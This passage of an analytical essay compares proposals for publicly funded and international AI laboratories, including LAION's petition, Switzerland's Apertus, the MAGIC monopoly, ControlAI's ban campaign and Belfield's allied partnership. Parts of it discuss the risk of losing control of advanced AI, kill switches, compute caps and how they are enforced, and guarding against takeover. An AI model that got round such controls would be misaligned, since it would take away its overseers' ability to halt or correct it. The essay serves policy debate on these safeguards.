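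Neither side got what it wanted. The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed the pause letter but that the companies had not stopped. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom". Much of the secrecy that LAION feared already existed without a pause, as OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or described its training data.

The two sides of this dispute also disagreed about what to fear. The philosopher Armin Grunwald, whom Hahn quotes, considered it pointless to worry about losing control to algorithms because, unlike their makers, they have no instinct for power. Some of the critics who commented on openPetition did worry about control. They objected to speeding up work on more powerful systems, and giving everyone access to them, before anyone knew how to steer them. Grunwald's argument would not reassure them, since a system can do great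 damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal without wanting power for its own sake.

Other commenters accused LAION of building its datasets from artists' work without permission and asked what data the new facility would use. The petition does not address this. A commenter identified as Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher in Oregon, supported such a facility but complained that LAION was overselling large language models, which he thought too untruthful for most applications. He underestimated how useful those models would become, but his wish for a wider range of methods, which CLAIRE shared, is harder to dismiss.

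### Why open weights might not be enough

Companies soon did part of what LAION had wanted governments to do. Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek published the weights of models that matched or beat GPT-4, without needing a state to build them a supercomputer. If LAION's aim was only an open copy of GPT-4, there is now little reason to build its facility.

Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023), an opinion piece from a European think tank, pointed out that LAION also wanted to democratise AI, both by releasing the technology openly and by putting its development under democratic oversight. Open weights from a company achieve only the first of these. The campaign for the second is called "public AI".

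Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the movement's fullest argument, under the slogan that if open source is to win, it must go public. They first circulated the paper in 2025, and Jitsev is among the co-authors of the revised version. They compare public AI to highways, libraries and water supplies, and define it by four principles:

- Public support means paying for the data, adaptation and running of models as well as their initial training.
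- Public access means that people outside the large companies can build, adapt and use competitive models.
- Public accountability means that institutions answerable to the public, such as governments, universities and non-profits, provide and maintain the models.
- Private commitments are promises on openness, safety and community control that governments would encourage or require companies to make.

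Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* (2025) defines public AI a little differently. It also requires a clear focus on public purposes, which would exclude a state-owned chatbot that merely competed for customers.

The reasoning starts from ordinary open source software, which a programmer can download, run on an ordinary computer, fix and send back improved. With a large AI model, this cycle breaks down at several points. Downloading the weights is free, but inference (running the model to answer queries) needs expensive chips for as long as anyone uses it. Developers also often keep secret the methods and data they use for post-training, which makes a raw model useful by teaching it to follow instructions and use other software. Finally, a company that serves millions of people learns from their questions and corrections, but the users of an open model are scattered across many separate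 services, so nobody can collect the same information to improve it.

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can be excluded. A file of model weights nearly meets this definition, but the paper compares the usable model to a free library so large that readers cannot find a book without hiring a guide, so in practice only people who can pay for the guide get to read the books.

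They have two further complaints about open weights. Outsiders cannot see how a company chose and filtered its training data, so they can test the model's answers but cannot properly check claims about its safety. Companies could also stop releasing open models. The paper cites a report that Llama 4 would be Meta's last open release, and notes that Alibaba withdrew a free version of its coding tool in April 2026. This risk is real but limited, since users would lose only the next model. That might matter little to a public hospital for a year or two, but a good deal after that.

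The evidence that public support would close the gap is mixed. In January 2026, users downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for Pythia and 170,000 for OLMo 3-7B, two models from non-profits. LAION's CLAP, which links language with sound, had 14 million monthly downloads. The paper treats LAION's record as proof that non-profits can keep up with companies when they have public supercomputers. But CLAP is a specialised model that costs far less to train than a frontier language model, so its success is much weaker evidence of what public money can do at the frontier.

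Europe's language models are a closer test of LAION's case for pooling compute. According to Tan and colleagues, separate projects for French, Finnish, Swedish and other languages divided the available public compute so thinly that none had enough to train a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a newer consortium of 20 institutions, has more than 10 million GPU hours on four European supercomputers, yet Tan and colleagues call its models so far "unremarkable" beside those of Alibaba or DeepSeek. The separate projects support LAION's case, but OpenEuroLLM suggests that a consortium with pooled compute can still produce mediocre models.

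Public projects can be slow, wasteful and easy for interest groups to capture. The paper responds by listing successes such as GPS, the internet and CERN. These are weak precedents because none of them had to keep up with private rivals. The paper also argues, more convincingly, that governments already spend large sums on AI products and could demand more openness in return.

### The Airbus plan in more detail

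The movement's most ambitious proposal for reaching the frontier is the "Public AI Company" in *Airbus for AI*, by Tan, the economist Diane Coyle and others. They suggest that members could bring in private companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, or public laboratories such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and Japan's RIKEN. They compare the national partners to airlines such as Iberia, which flies Airbus aircraft.

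One reason for a joint company is that national champions are easy to buy. The Finnish start-up Silo AI used public supercomputers before the American chip maker AMD acquired it. A joint company would also reduce duplication, since several laboratories now pay separately to train similar base models. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan estimate that a shared laboratory would let its partners move up to 70 per cent of their spending on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, to adapting and distributing models, but they do not explain how they reached this figure.

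The plan has an unresolved conflict over money. Taylor and Tan want the laboratory to give its base models away. *Airbus for AI* calls for a company whose survival depends on competing with ChatGPT, and acknowledges that open source is "a mode of production, not a business model". The national partners could charge for running the models, but anyone else could download the same files and offer the service more cheaply, so governments would probably have to keep paying for training.

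Tan and colleagues are more realistic about the risk of political interference. They would allow no permanent national quotas and would plan for an orderly shutdown if the company missed its targets. They also propose to start small, with ten people working for three months and roughly $150,000 of computing (about 100,000 GPU hours). Such a trial could test whether the partners can work together and whether anyone wants the product, but not whether they can build a frontier model.

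In September 2025, Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* described the team as "actively incubating the idea". The 2026 position paper still lists it among approaches under development.

### Apertus, a public model with a public service

Switzerland has gone further than the petition or the Airbus plan, though on its own and at a smaller scale. On 2 September 2025, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and the public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus, a fully open-source language model that anyone may use, including commercially.

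*Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes how a team built Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, using 4,096 chips. They removed more than 2.5 million documents from widely used datasets because the owners of the source websites had since opted out of AI training. About 20 researchers gave most of their time to the project for six months, and some 80 others contributed less.

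The final training run took 6 million GPU hours, and the whole project perhaps 10 million. Sanders and Schneier put the computing cost at $36 million to $100 million, assuming commercial rates of $6 to $10 an hour. *Airbus for AI* budgets only about $1.50 an hour, which would put the cost at $9 million to $15 million. A small rich country can afford either amount. LAION's facility, with 100,000 chips of the same kind, could in theory have finished the final run in two and a half days.

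Apertus was far behind the frontier. It scored 69.6 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against more than 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. Sanders and Schneier compare it to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. Apertus also scored below OLMo 2, an open model less than half its size from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, so lack of scale cannot fully explain why it lagged.

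Imanol Schlag, the project's co-leader, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The article announces a version released in 2026 that also understands images and audio. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament for politicians who have changed their position. For modest uses like these, a city or newspaper might reasonably prefer a weaker model that it controls.

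The Public AI Inference Utility lets people outside Switzerland use Apertus without owning the hardware to run it. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) compares the service to a water or electricity supply. A user types a question on the website, and the software passes it to one of several partners that have donated computing time. The first partners included the Swiss supercomputing centre, AI Singapore, Australia's National Computational Infrastructure and Amazon Web Services. Public AI reported more than 15,000 users in the first week, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's.

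As of 2026 the utility was still running on donated compute. Donations are a poor basis for a growing service, and its managers have considered advertising, usage fees and paid subscriptions. The Swiss team also helped found a cooperative to look after the model because, as Schlag told Sanders and Schneier, much of this work doesn't lead to publications or tenure. Amazon is one of the donors, which is a little awkward for a project meant to reduce dependence on large companies, although the utility can move queries to other partners if Amazon leaves.

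Apertus does better on public support and access than on accountability. Public institutions paid for it and run it, but its scientists keep it independent of politicians and do not want to give up decisions about their own project. They wrote a charter of values for the model and then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97 per cent of its principles. The survey is little evidence of democratic control, because it was small and asked about principles that are easy to agree with, such as personal autonomy and sustainability. LAION wants oversight by elected institutions, which would be much harder to achieve, and the Swiss researchers' reluctance suggests that scientists who support public AI may not welcome it.

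The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, helps fund the utility and gave Tan a grant to write *Airbus for AI*. It has also run a grant programme on AI-driven concentration of power. The camps that argued in 2023 therefore share at least this worry, though they still disagree about how fast frontier research should go.

### Doubts about scale

Some of the sharpest objections to a giant public computer come from people who also want AI to serve the public. *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), an essay collection from the AI Now Institute, an American research institute critical of large technology companies, asks whether Europe should be trying to build large-scale AI. Its editors want governments to examine the claim that such investment benefits society before they spend the money, and they point to weak evidence for large productivity gains. AI has become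 far more capable since 2024, which weakens this part of their case, but it is still unclear who will receive the gains.

Their argument about market power has held up better. A public order for 100,000 accelerators would probably send billions to Nvidia, which already dominates its market. The economist Cecilia Rikap describes the industry as a core of large technology companies surrounded by a changing periphery of start-ups. In her view, more European start-ups would strengthen the core, because the large companies control the data, computing and distribution that newcomers need. Mistral, for instance, distributes models through Microsoft's cloud. Open models from a public laboratory could also strengthen the core, and the public AI advocates concede that Meta would benefit if governments paid for inference.

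This is a stronger reason to attach conditions to public money, as AI Now recommends, than to withhold it, because a government that builds nothing still buys AI from the same companies, with less bargaining power.

AI Now also warns that infrastructure for training large models "cannot easily be repurposed for other kinds of uses". This seems too strong as a claim about the machines, since scientists use JUWELS for quantum calculations as well as for AI, and a cluster that trains models can also run them. The warning applies better to the site. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* notes that large AI centres tie up energy, water, land and grid capacity for years. Data centres already use a fifth of Ireland's electricity, according to AI Now. The Apertus team trained its model on Swiss hydropower, but few countries have enough clean electricity to spare for a machine more than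 twenty times larger.

These doubts have grown now that the EU plans "gigafactories", data centres of about the size LAION asked for. In *AI gigafactories require political decisions* (University of Copenhagen, 2026), Danish researchers complain that there has been too little democratic debate about what the facilities are for. *Built for Purpose*, from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that also supports public AI, finds that the plan puts too much weight on Europe's past shortage of compute. Even Open Future, which welcomed LAION's petition, now stresses in its *European Public AI Policy Brief* that many public-interest applications do not need extreme amounts of compute. It would prefer centres that serve many kinds of users to ones built around frontier training.

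The disagreement depends largely on how much the best models matter. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* treats AI as a "normal technology" and sets aside predictions of human-level AI within a decade. On that view, a family of decent open models would meet most public needs, and the money should go into data, adaptation and inference. But if frontier models keep pulling ahead on work such as scientific research, a public sector with only decent models will go on renting the best ones from companies. The use of Apertus for a translation service in Ticino is good evidence that modest models have public uses, but not that they are enough for a research hospital.

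## Joint projects proposed for safety: one closed laboratory, shared safety research, or an allied project

LAION and the public AI movement want many more people to be able to build and study powerful models. Safety proposals are instead motivated by the worry that developers are already building such models faster than anyone can learn to control them. The most extreme proposal would create a single closed laboratory with a legal monopoly. A milder one would set up a shared centre for safety research and leave companies in business, and a third would join the United States, its allies and the big technology companies in one venture.

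### MAGIC, a laboratory with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the most drastic kind of CERN for AI. The consortium would have an exclusive mandate, meaning that only it could develop advanced AI and its member states would outlaw such work everywhere else. Andrea Miotti, then at Conjecture, an AI company in London, also founded ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) turned the idea into demands for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023.

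Miotti and Wasil are concerned with the threat of human extinction, which they trace to "scaling", meaning building ever larger and more autonomous systems whose inner workings nobody understands.

MAGIC would bring leading researchers from the member states into one facility. Companies could keep making narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans or detects fraud, but would have to leave the most advanced general-purpose AI to MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that CERN and ITER also have sole control of their machines. This is a weak precedent because those machines are unique due to their high cost, and no law forbids building a second collider.

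MAGIC's researchers would begin with models of about GPT-4's ability and try to make them interpretable, so that people can follow how a model reaches an answer, and bounded, so that people know in advance what it cannot do. They would move on to more capable models only after matching existing ones with a provably safe design. If the proof failed, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for safer designs. One of their examples is cognitive emulation, which would imitate human reasoning in predictable steps and was Conjecture's own research programme.

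The building would be among the most secure on Earth. Its most sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and risk prison for disclosing secrets. They could not take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

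Any state could join by treaty, and members would share the benefits. These would at first be scientific advances from narrow systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Income from general-purpose systems would follow once MAGIC judged them safe. Broad membership makes a ban more effective but also increases the number of people who might leak secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore admit many states to the moratorium but far fewer scientists to the most advanced research, so a small member could give up the right to build advanced AI without its own experts ever seeing that research.

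### The compute cap

Member states would enforce the monopoly with a compute cap, a legal limit on the processing used in any training run outside MAGIC. Both papers put the limit at 10²⁴ floating point operations (FLOP), or a trillion trillion single steps of arithmetic. Miotti and Wasil describe this as around the size of ChatGPT. They add a lower "danger threshold", which creates three tiers:

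- Below the danger threshold, anyone may train a model without involving MAGIC.
- Between the danger threshold and the cap, a company must first convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction is acceptably low.
- Above the cap, only MAGIC may train a model.

The middle tier might be empty in practice because, as Miotti and Wasil concede, experts do not yet know how to show that an AI system is safe. Their examples of what might count as evidence include proof that getting around a model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000.

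The cap was low even in 2023. Training GPT-4 had already taken about twenty times as much compute, according to figures in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A US executive order from the same period, since revoked, required developers only to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the proposed cap.

The cap is aimed at a few companies racing towards superintelligence, but it would also stop universities from training a fairly modest public model like Switzerland's Apertus on a national supercomputer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which puts Apertus at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the limit. The machine that LAION asked for could reach the limit in about ten hours.

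To enforce the cap, governments would order cloud-computing companies, whose data centres most AI developers rent, to block larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because these companies already record how much compute their customers use. This works best when the cloud company and the developer are different firms, but Google is both and would be policing itself. Governments would later also have to track chips in a "chip directory" and impose export controls on countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it.

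### From a race to a monopoly

The case for a monopoly is that competition discourages safety. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to carry a "safety tax", because keeping a model off the internet or training it with less compute makes it less capable and harder to sell. A developer that takes these precautions therefore falls behind competitors that don't.

Miotti and Wasil argue that promises by companies would not solve the problem. The voluntary safety policies of 2023 allowed a company to break its own rules if it thought a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk. Tests on finished models might come too late, since a system could become dangerous during training. Governments would therefore have to stop dangerous training before it began, and do so everywhere, because a single exempt company could restart the race.

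This reasoning is fairly strong if one accepts that nobody yet knows how to control such systems. But it justifies a ban, and a ban does not require a laboratory. Two good reasons for also having a laboratory are that someone has to do the research if people are ever to use powerful AI safely, and that states are more likely to accept a ban if they get something in return. The drawback is that one institution would continue building what everyone else had agreed not to build.

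Checking compliance with a ban would be hard, and would get harder because better methods produce a more capable model from the same compute each year. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. Hausenloy and colleagues answer that MAGIC would lower the cap over time, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, including many owned by universities and ordinary businesses.

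Open weights make the problem worse because a developer could train a published model further in a run below the cap, unless the rule also counted the compute used to train the original.

### One laboratory, one set of mistakes

If MAGIC's scientists wrongly judged a system to be safe, no independent group would have the means to find the error. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though a network would be harder to secure.

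Theft from a single laboratory could be just as serious, because the thief would get the world's best work in one break-in. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But the project kept its secrets from the public much better than from the Soviet Union. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the project, was one of many.

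The two papers cover the concentration of power least. MAGIC would set the compute cap, be the only body exempt from it, and certify the regulators who judged companies. It would also maintain a "kill switch" that officials could use in an emergency to halt other developers' training runs or withdraw their models. Its defenders reply that a few private companies now make these decisions with no democratic oversight, and that MAGIC would give every member state a part in them. That is a fair criticism of the present arrangement, but neither paper contains a voting rule or a way to appeal against MAGIC's decisions, and many of the states that might join are not democracies.

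*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a later proposal that builds on MAGIC, proposes guarding against a takeover by letting each participating state halt development. This power would protect members from one another, but any government could also use it to stop the work for reasons unrelated to safety.

The United States and China would both have to agree. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave political feasibility aside. Miotti and Wasil do propose a route:

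- A major country such as the United States or Britain would adopt a national compute cap.
- It would build its own kill switch and hold regular drills, in which officials might have ChatGPT withdrawn for a few minutes.
- It would then draft a treaty, and most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months of the 2023 summit.

Miotti and Wasil counted China among the powers that would have to agree, and members would use sanctions and chip export controls to bring in states that refused. The twelve months passed without a national cap or a treaty. They also cite a poll commissioned by ControlAI in which 78 per cent of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, though a watchdog would be a much smaller step than a worldwide monopoly.

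### The ban without the laboratory

Miotti still supports the ban but has largely dropped the laboratory. Miotti's October 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, allowed for both. Its first phase would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then stabilise the ban, and research on powerful AI under human control would follow. Readers discussing the plan online mention a joint project called GUARD, which one compared to a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. Another objected that monitoring large data centres would not easily stop progress in algorithms, a difficulty MAGIC also faced.

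By March 2026 the emphasis had shifted to prohibition, and *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) called for national laws against developing superintelligence and for international agreements modelled on those that limit nuclear weapons. In online comments, Miotti wrote that it was "unclear to us" whether suitable institutions should eventually try to develop superintelligence safely, but that an enforced global ban would have to come first. Connor Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture, now leads ControlAI's work in the United States.

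This narrower campaign has won more political support than MAGIC did. More than 110 British lawmakers had backed it by early 2026, according to Miotti, and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* urges Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* lists ControlAI as a supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the US Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Miotti and Wasil had wanted national governments to build up similar powers before an international body took them on.

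ControlAI's new position is more consistent, because it no longer has to explain why one institution should build what it wants to forbid. But it has given up the shared research and benefits that were meant to attract reluctant states to MAGIC, so it has less to offer a government that does not already fear extinction.

### An AI Safety Project without a monopoly

A joint laboratory could also work on safety while leaving private developers free to continue their work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, whose eleven co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposes such a laboratory, called the AI Safety Project. The paper considers dangers beyond extinction, including chemical weapons, cyberattacks and accidents in systems that people rely on.

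They also thought that companies and states might underfund safety research, since everyone benefits from it no matter who pays. A shared project would pool the money and attract scientists who would not otherwise work on safety.

The American and British governments would probably lead the project with AI companies and civil society groups, because countries differ in how seriously they take the risks. Membership would widen later so that developers worldwide would recognise the results.

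The co-authors doubt that companies would let outsiders examine their best models. A researcher with access might copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, or learn enough about the design to rebuild it. This could spread dangerous technology as well as harm the company commercially. They suggest restricting membership, dividing up sensitive information and reviewing results internally.

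How much access researchers need depends on what they study. They can develop tests for dangerous abilities by sending queries to a model that stays on the company's servers. Studying a network's inner workings requires the weights, but an older model may be good enough, and the release of strong open models since 2023 has made this research easier. These two kinds of research cover much useful work, but the laboratory would still depend on the companies for access to their newest models.

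The other doubt, which Chatham House also raises, is that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies. The paper suggests dual appointments or advisory roles. These would help, but a researcher with two employers would be in an awkward position if they found something one employer wanted to keep quiet. The paper leaves open whether the project would be the best way to improve safety.

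Governments have so far preferred a looser arrangement. Belfield describes a network of public AI safety institutes in ten countries and the EU's AI Office that is meant to test frontier models. Researchers have also drawn up a common agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which covers tests for dangerous abilities, secure facilities for evaluating models and the risk of losing control of them. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names people from Meta, the Chinese company ByteDance and ControlAI among those involved. It is encouraging that such different organisations will discuss the same research priorities. But agreeing on priorities is much easier than paying for a laboratory, and it does not give anyone access to a company's models.

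### The Frontier AI Collaborative

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* also proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, mainly to bring advanced AI to people whom companies serve badly, for example because commercial models may work poorly in their languages or cost too much. The Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies, partly modelled on Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. The Collaborative could buy access to companies' existing models or pay companies to develop suitable ones. It has more in common with the public AI movement than with MAGIC.

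The co-authors also see a possible safety benefit, which they call speculative. States could earn membership by adopting stricter rules for AI or accepting limits on its military use. A neutral coalition with powerful AI might make a race between great powers less dangerous, because falling behind would matter less. Its experts could also use advanced models to repair security flaws in essential infrastructure or detect disinformation campaigns.

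These aims conflict. A model strong enough to defend against dangerous AI could also do great harm, and the Collaborative would exist to widen access to such models. The proposed solution is to restrict the movement of weights and exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, although some of the people the Collaborative was meant to help live in those states.

The co-authors are no more confident about its value as development aid. Many poor countries lack the training, infrastructure and local businesses that would make advanced AI useful, and other kinds of aid might do more for the same money.

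### Belfield's alliance of states and companies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would join the United States with countries such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. It would also include chip firms such as Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC, and AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Together they would build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models, possibly up to AGI.

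China would not be a member. Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", because frontier AI has far more military importance than CERN's physics and the danger of espionage would be too great. Belfield thinks a closer comparison is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with several allies, who shared the cost and received different levels of access depending on their contributions. The programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

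The plan assumes that training costs will keep rising. If past trends continued, Belfield expected that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 and need as much electricity as a city of a million people. The total investment would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the largest technology companies, a rich state or a group of states could then compete. Belfield ranked these three possibilities from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven criteria.

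| Criterion | What it means | Companies | One state | United States and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair and share its benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot steal the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys a system before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | Developers do not race and take shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
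| Peaceful | Rival states have little reason to respond with force | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Those in control are unlikely to use AI against people's rights or democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project has a real chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranking is based mostly on incentives. Companies compete for customers and do not pay for all the harm they might cause. A single government can impose strict security, but its rivals may fear an attack and its own leaders may misuse the technology. Allies would have to explain their plans to one another, making it harder for one leader to hide a training run or prepare a surprise attack.

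The allied project ranks first on five criteria, but this is less decisive than it looks because the "non-adversarial" and "peaceful" criteria overlap a good deal and ranks do not show how large the differences are. Feasibility also deserves more weight than the other criteria, since a project must start before it can provide safety or legitimacy. The table omits a worldwide laboratory like MAGIC and regulation without any joint project, though Belfield discusses regulation and inspection elsewhere in the paper. Belfield presents the comparison as a contribution to the debate rather than an attempt to settle it.

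The ranking also depends on allies being able to restrain the United States. Yet Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions, with allies and companies only "notified and consulted". The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. An unhappy ally could withdraw, and some allies have leverage because the Dutch firm ASML and Taiwan's TSMC are essential to making advanced chips. But Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies would risk losing American military protection by joining a rival project. In practice, the partnership might be much closer to a national project than it appears in the table.

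*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) identifies seven safety features to reduce the risks if the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Some of the weaknesses that Belfield finds in national projects may therefore depend on how a government designs the project.

### Companies inside the partnership

Belfield wants the partnership to grow in stages. The members would begin by promising to buy the next generation of AI chips, then build a cluster and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot worked, they would repeat the process on a larger scale every year or two. Governments would have several chances to stop before spending the full amount. They would not have these chances with MAGIC, because its ban has to cover everyone from the start.

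The remaining private and national projects could join later. Belfield would not ban companies from training frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively. Other developers could buy those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Companies could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's without joining, but those that joined could profit from the shared work.

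This is a gentler route to something like MAGIC's monopoly. Belfield acknowledges that the number of frontier projects might fall from perhaps four to one, with less variety and more bureaucracy, and wants American courts and Congress to oversee the remaining project. Companies might prefer this to prohibition because they would still have a business. But a chipmaker that could choose its customers would have little reason to give one buyer priority unless governments paid it well or forced it to.

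Security would also change how researchers work. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop organised criminals, but protection against hostile states requires the fourth or fifth. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their own phones, undergo intrusive vetting and ask permission to travel to conferences. Belfield expects this to hurt recruitment and slow research. MAGIC would have the same problem, but a worldwide ban would leave its scientists with fewer other places to work.

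The partnership's largest weakness as a safety measure is that China could keep developing advanced AI. Belfield hopes that a clear lead in chips and talent would give the allies time to test their systems properly. They could also reassure China by sharing risk assessments and allowing some inspections. But China would have to trust a project meant partly to keep it behind, and Belfield concedes that China might feel threatened. MAGIC's supporters would say that the partnership leaves the most dangerous race in place. Belfield's supporters could answer that a treaty with China would help only if someone could get it signed.

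### Later calls for a laboratory or for rules

Some recent proposals still call for a laboratory. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a memo that Bengio co-signed, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" to build frontier models. Forethought, the research group where the philosopher William MacAskill works, has proposed an Intelsat-style project for AGI.

The 2026 calls for a pause or ban are mostly calls for rules. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no major politician in the United States had proposed banning superintelligence outright before Senator Sanders did. MeriTalk reports that his bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress set federal safety rules, and would create a cabinet-level agency to regulate the technology. A government could adopt such a law much sooner than it could build an international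 laboratory, but the law would bind only developers within that government's reach. Sanders wants a ban "at home and around the world", which would require a treaty.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) draft such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop dangerous research through legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that new methods of building AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. Agreements of this kind avoid the danger of giving one laboratory a monopoly. But a ban on "premature" development can end only when someone has shown how to build superintelligence safely, and these agreements leave open who would do that research, which MAGIC was supposed to do.

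## Two designs that combine independence with safety

MAGIC would put frontier AI under a worldwide monopoly, and Belfield's partnership would put it under American leadership. Two other plans would have European and other middle-sized countries build their own frontier models, to depend less on American and Chinese companies and to develop safer AI. The Centre for Future Generations set out the more detailed plan in two reports, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The other plan is the November 2025 memo, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, whose 29 signatories include Holger Hoos of CAIRNE and Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists worried about severe harm from AI.

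### A research programme for trustworthy AI

Juijn and colleagues regard trustworthy AI as an unsolved scientific problem, and solving it would be their laboratory's core mission. They advise against using the same methods as American companies to compete with them, because the companies have more experience, years of secret know-how and better hardware. The laboratory would instead run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches. One could combine neural networks with formal reasoning. Another could build systems with a mathematical proof that they stay within set limits, work that the British research agency ARIA was already funding with £59 million. A third could make "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning, as Conjecture was trying to do. A fourth could study mechanistic interpretability, the search for patterns inside a neural network that correspond to particular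 ideas. Anthropic demonstrated the technique by altering one such pattern in its Claude model, which then kept turning conversations towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

The argument for funding several approaches at once is that companies mostly copy one another and so are likely to fail in the same way. This variety also partly answers the objection to MAGIC that nobody could correct a single laboratory's mistakes, although one management would still decide how to divide the chips. The Centre for Future Generations wants the whole effort to be worthwhile even if only about one programme in ten meets its goal.

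The laboratory would also train large general-purpose models like those already on sale, to earn money, gain experience and supply parts for more elaborate systems. This makes its mission less clear than it first appears. The 2025 blueprint's basic requirements are that the laboratory improve Europe's competitiveness and security from day one, and that it eventually be able to advance the world's most capable AI responsibly. The economic results are therefore due before the scientific ones. To keep short-term projects from displacing the science, at least 25 per cent of spending on compute and staff would go to "foundational" research on how AI systems work and how to make them reliable. The rest would pay for scaling up promising methods, building applications and developing hardware.

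The Centre for Future Generations would organise this research in two ways. Most of the open work would follow the ARPA model. A programme director would spend three months refining a plan with a panel of independent experts, then have five to seven years to carry it out by paying universities and companies across Europe. In-house teams would do work that is sensitive or needs people to stay together for years, such as training large models. "Systems engineers" would look for practical uses and connect programmes that depend on one another, for instance when a new algorithm needs a chip that nobody yet makes.

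This addresses the dispute over one site or a network better than CLAIRE's hub of visiting scientists does. The people who build models would work together permanently in one well-connected city, while other member countries would still receive grants. The chips could be elsewhere, wherever there is enough land and reliable power.

### 200,000 superchips

Juijn and colleagues calculated that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on at most five campuses, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two accelerators, so this is about four times the size of the machine LAION asked for. At the time, the EU's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, most of them from older generations. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2024.

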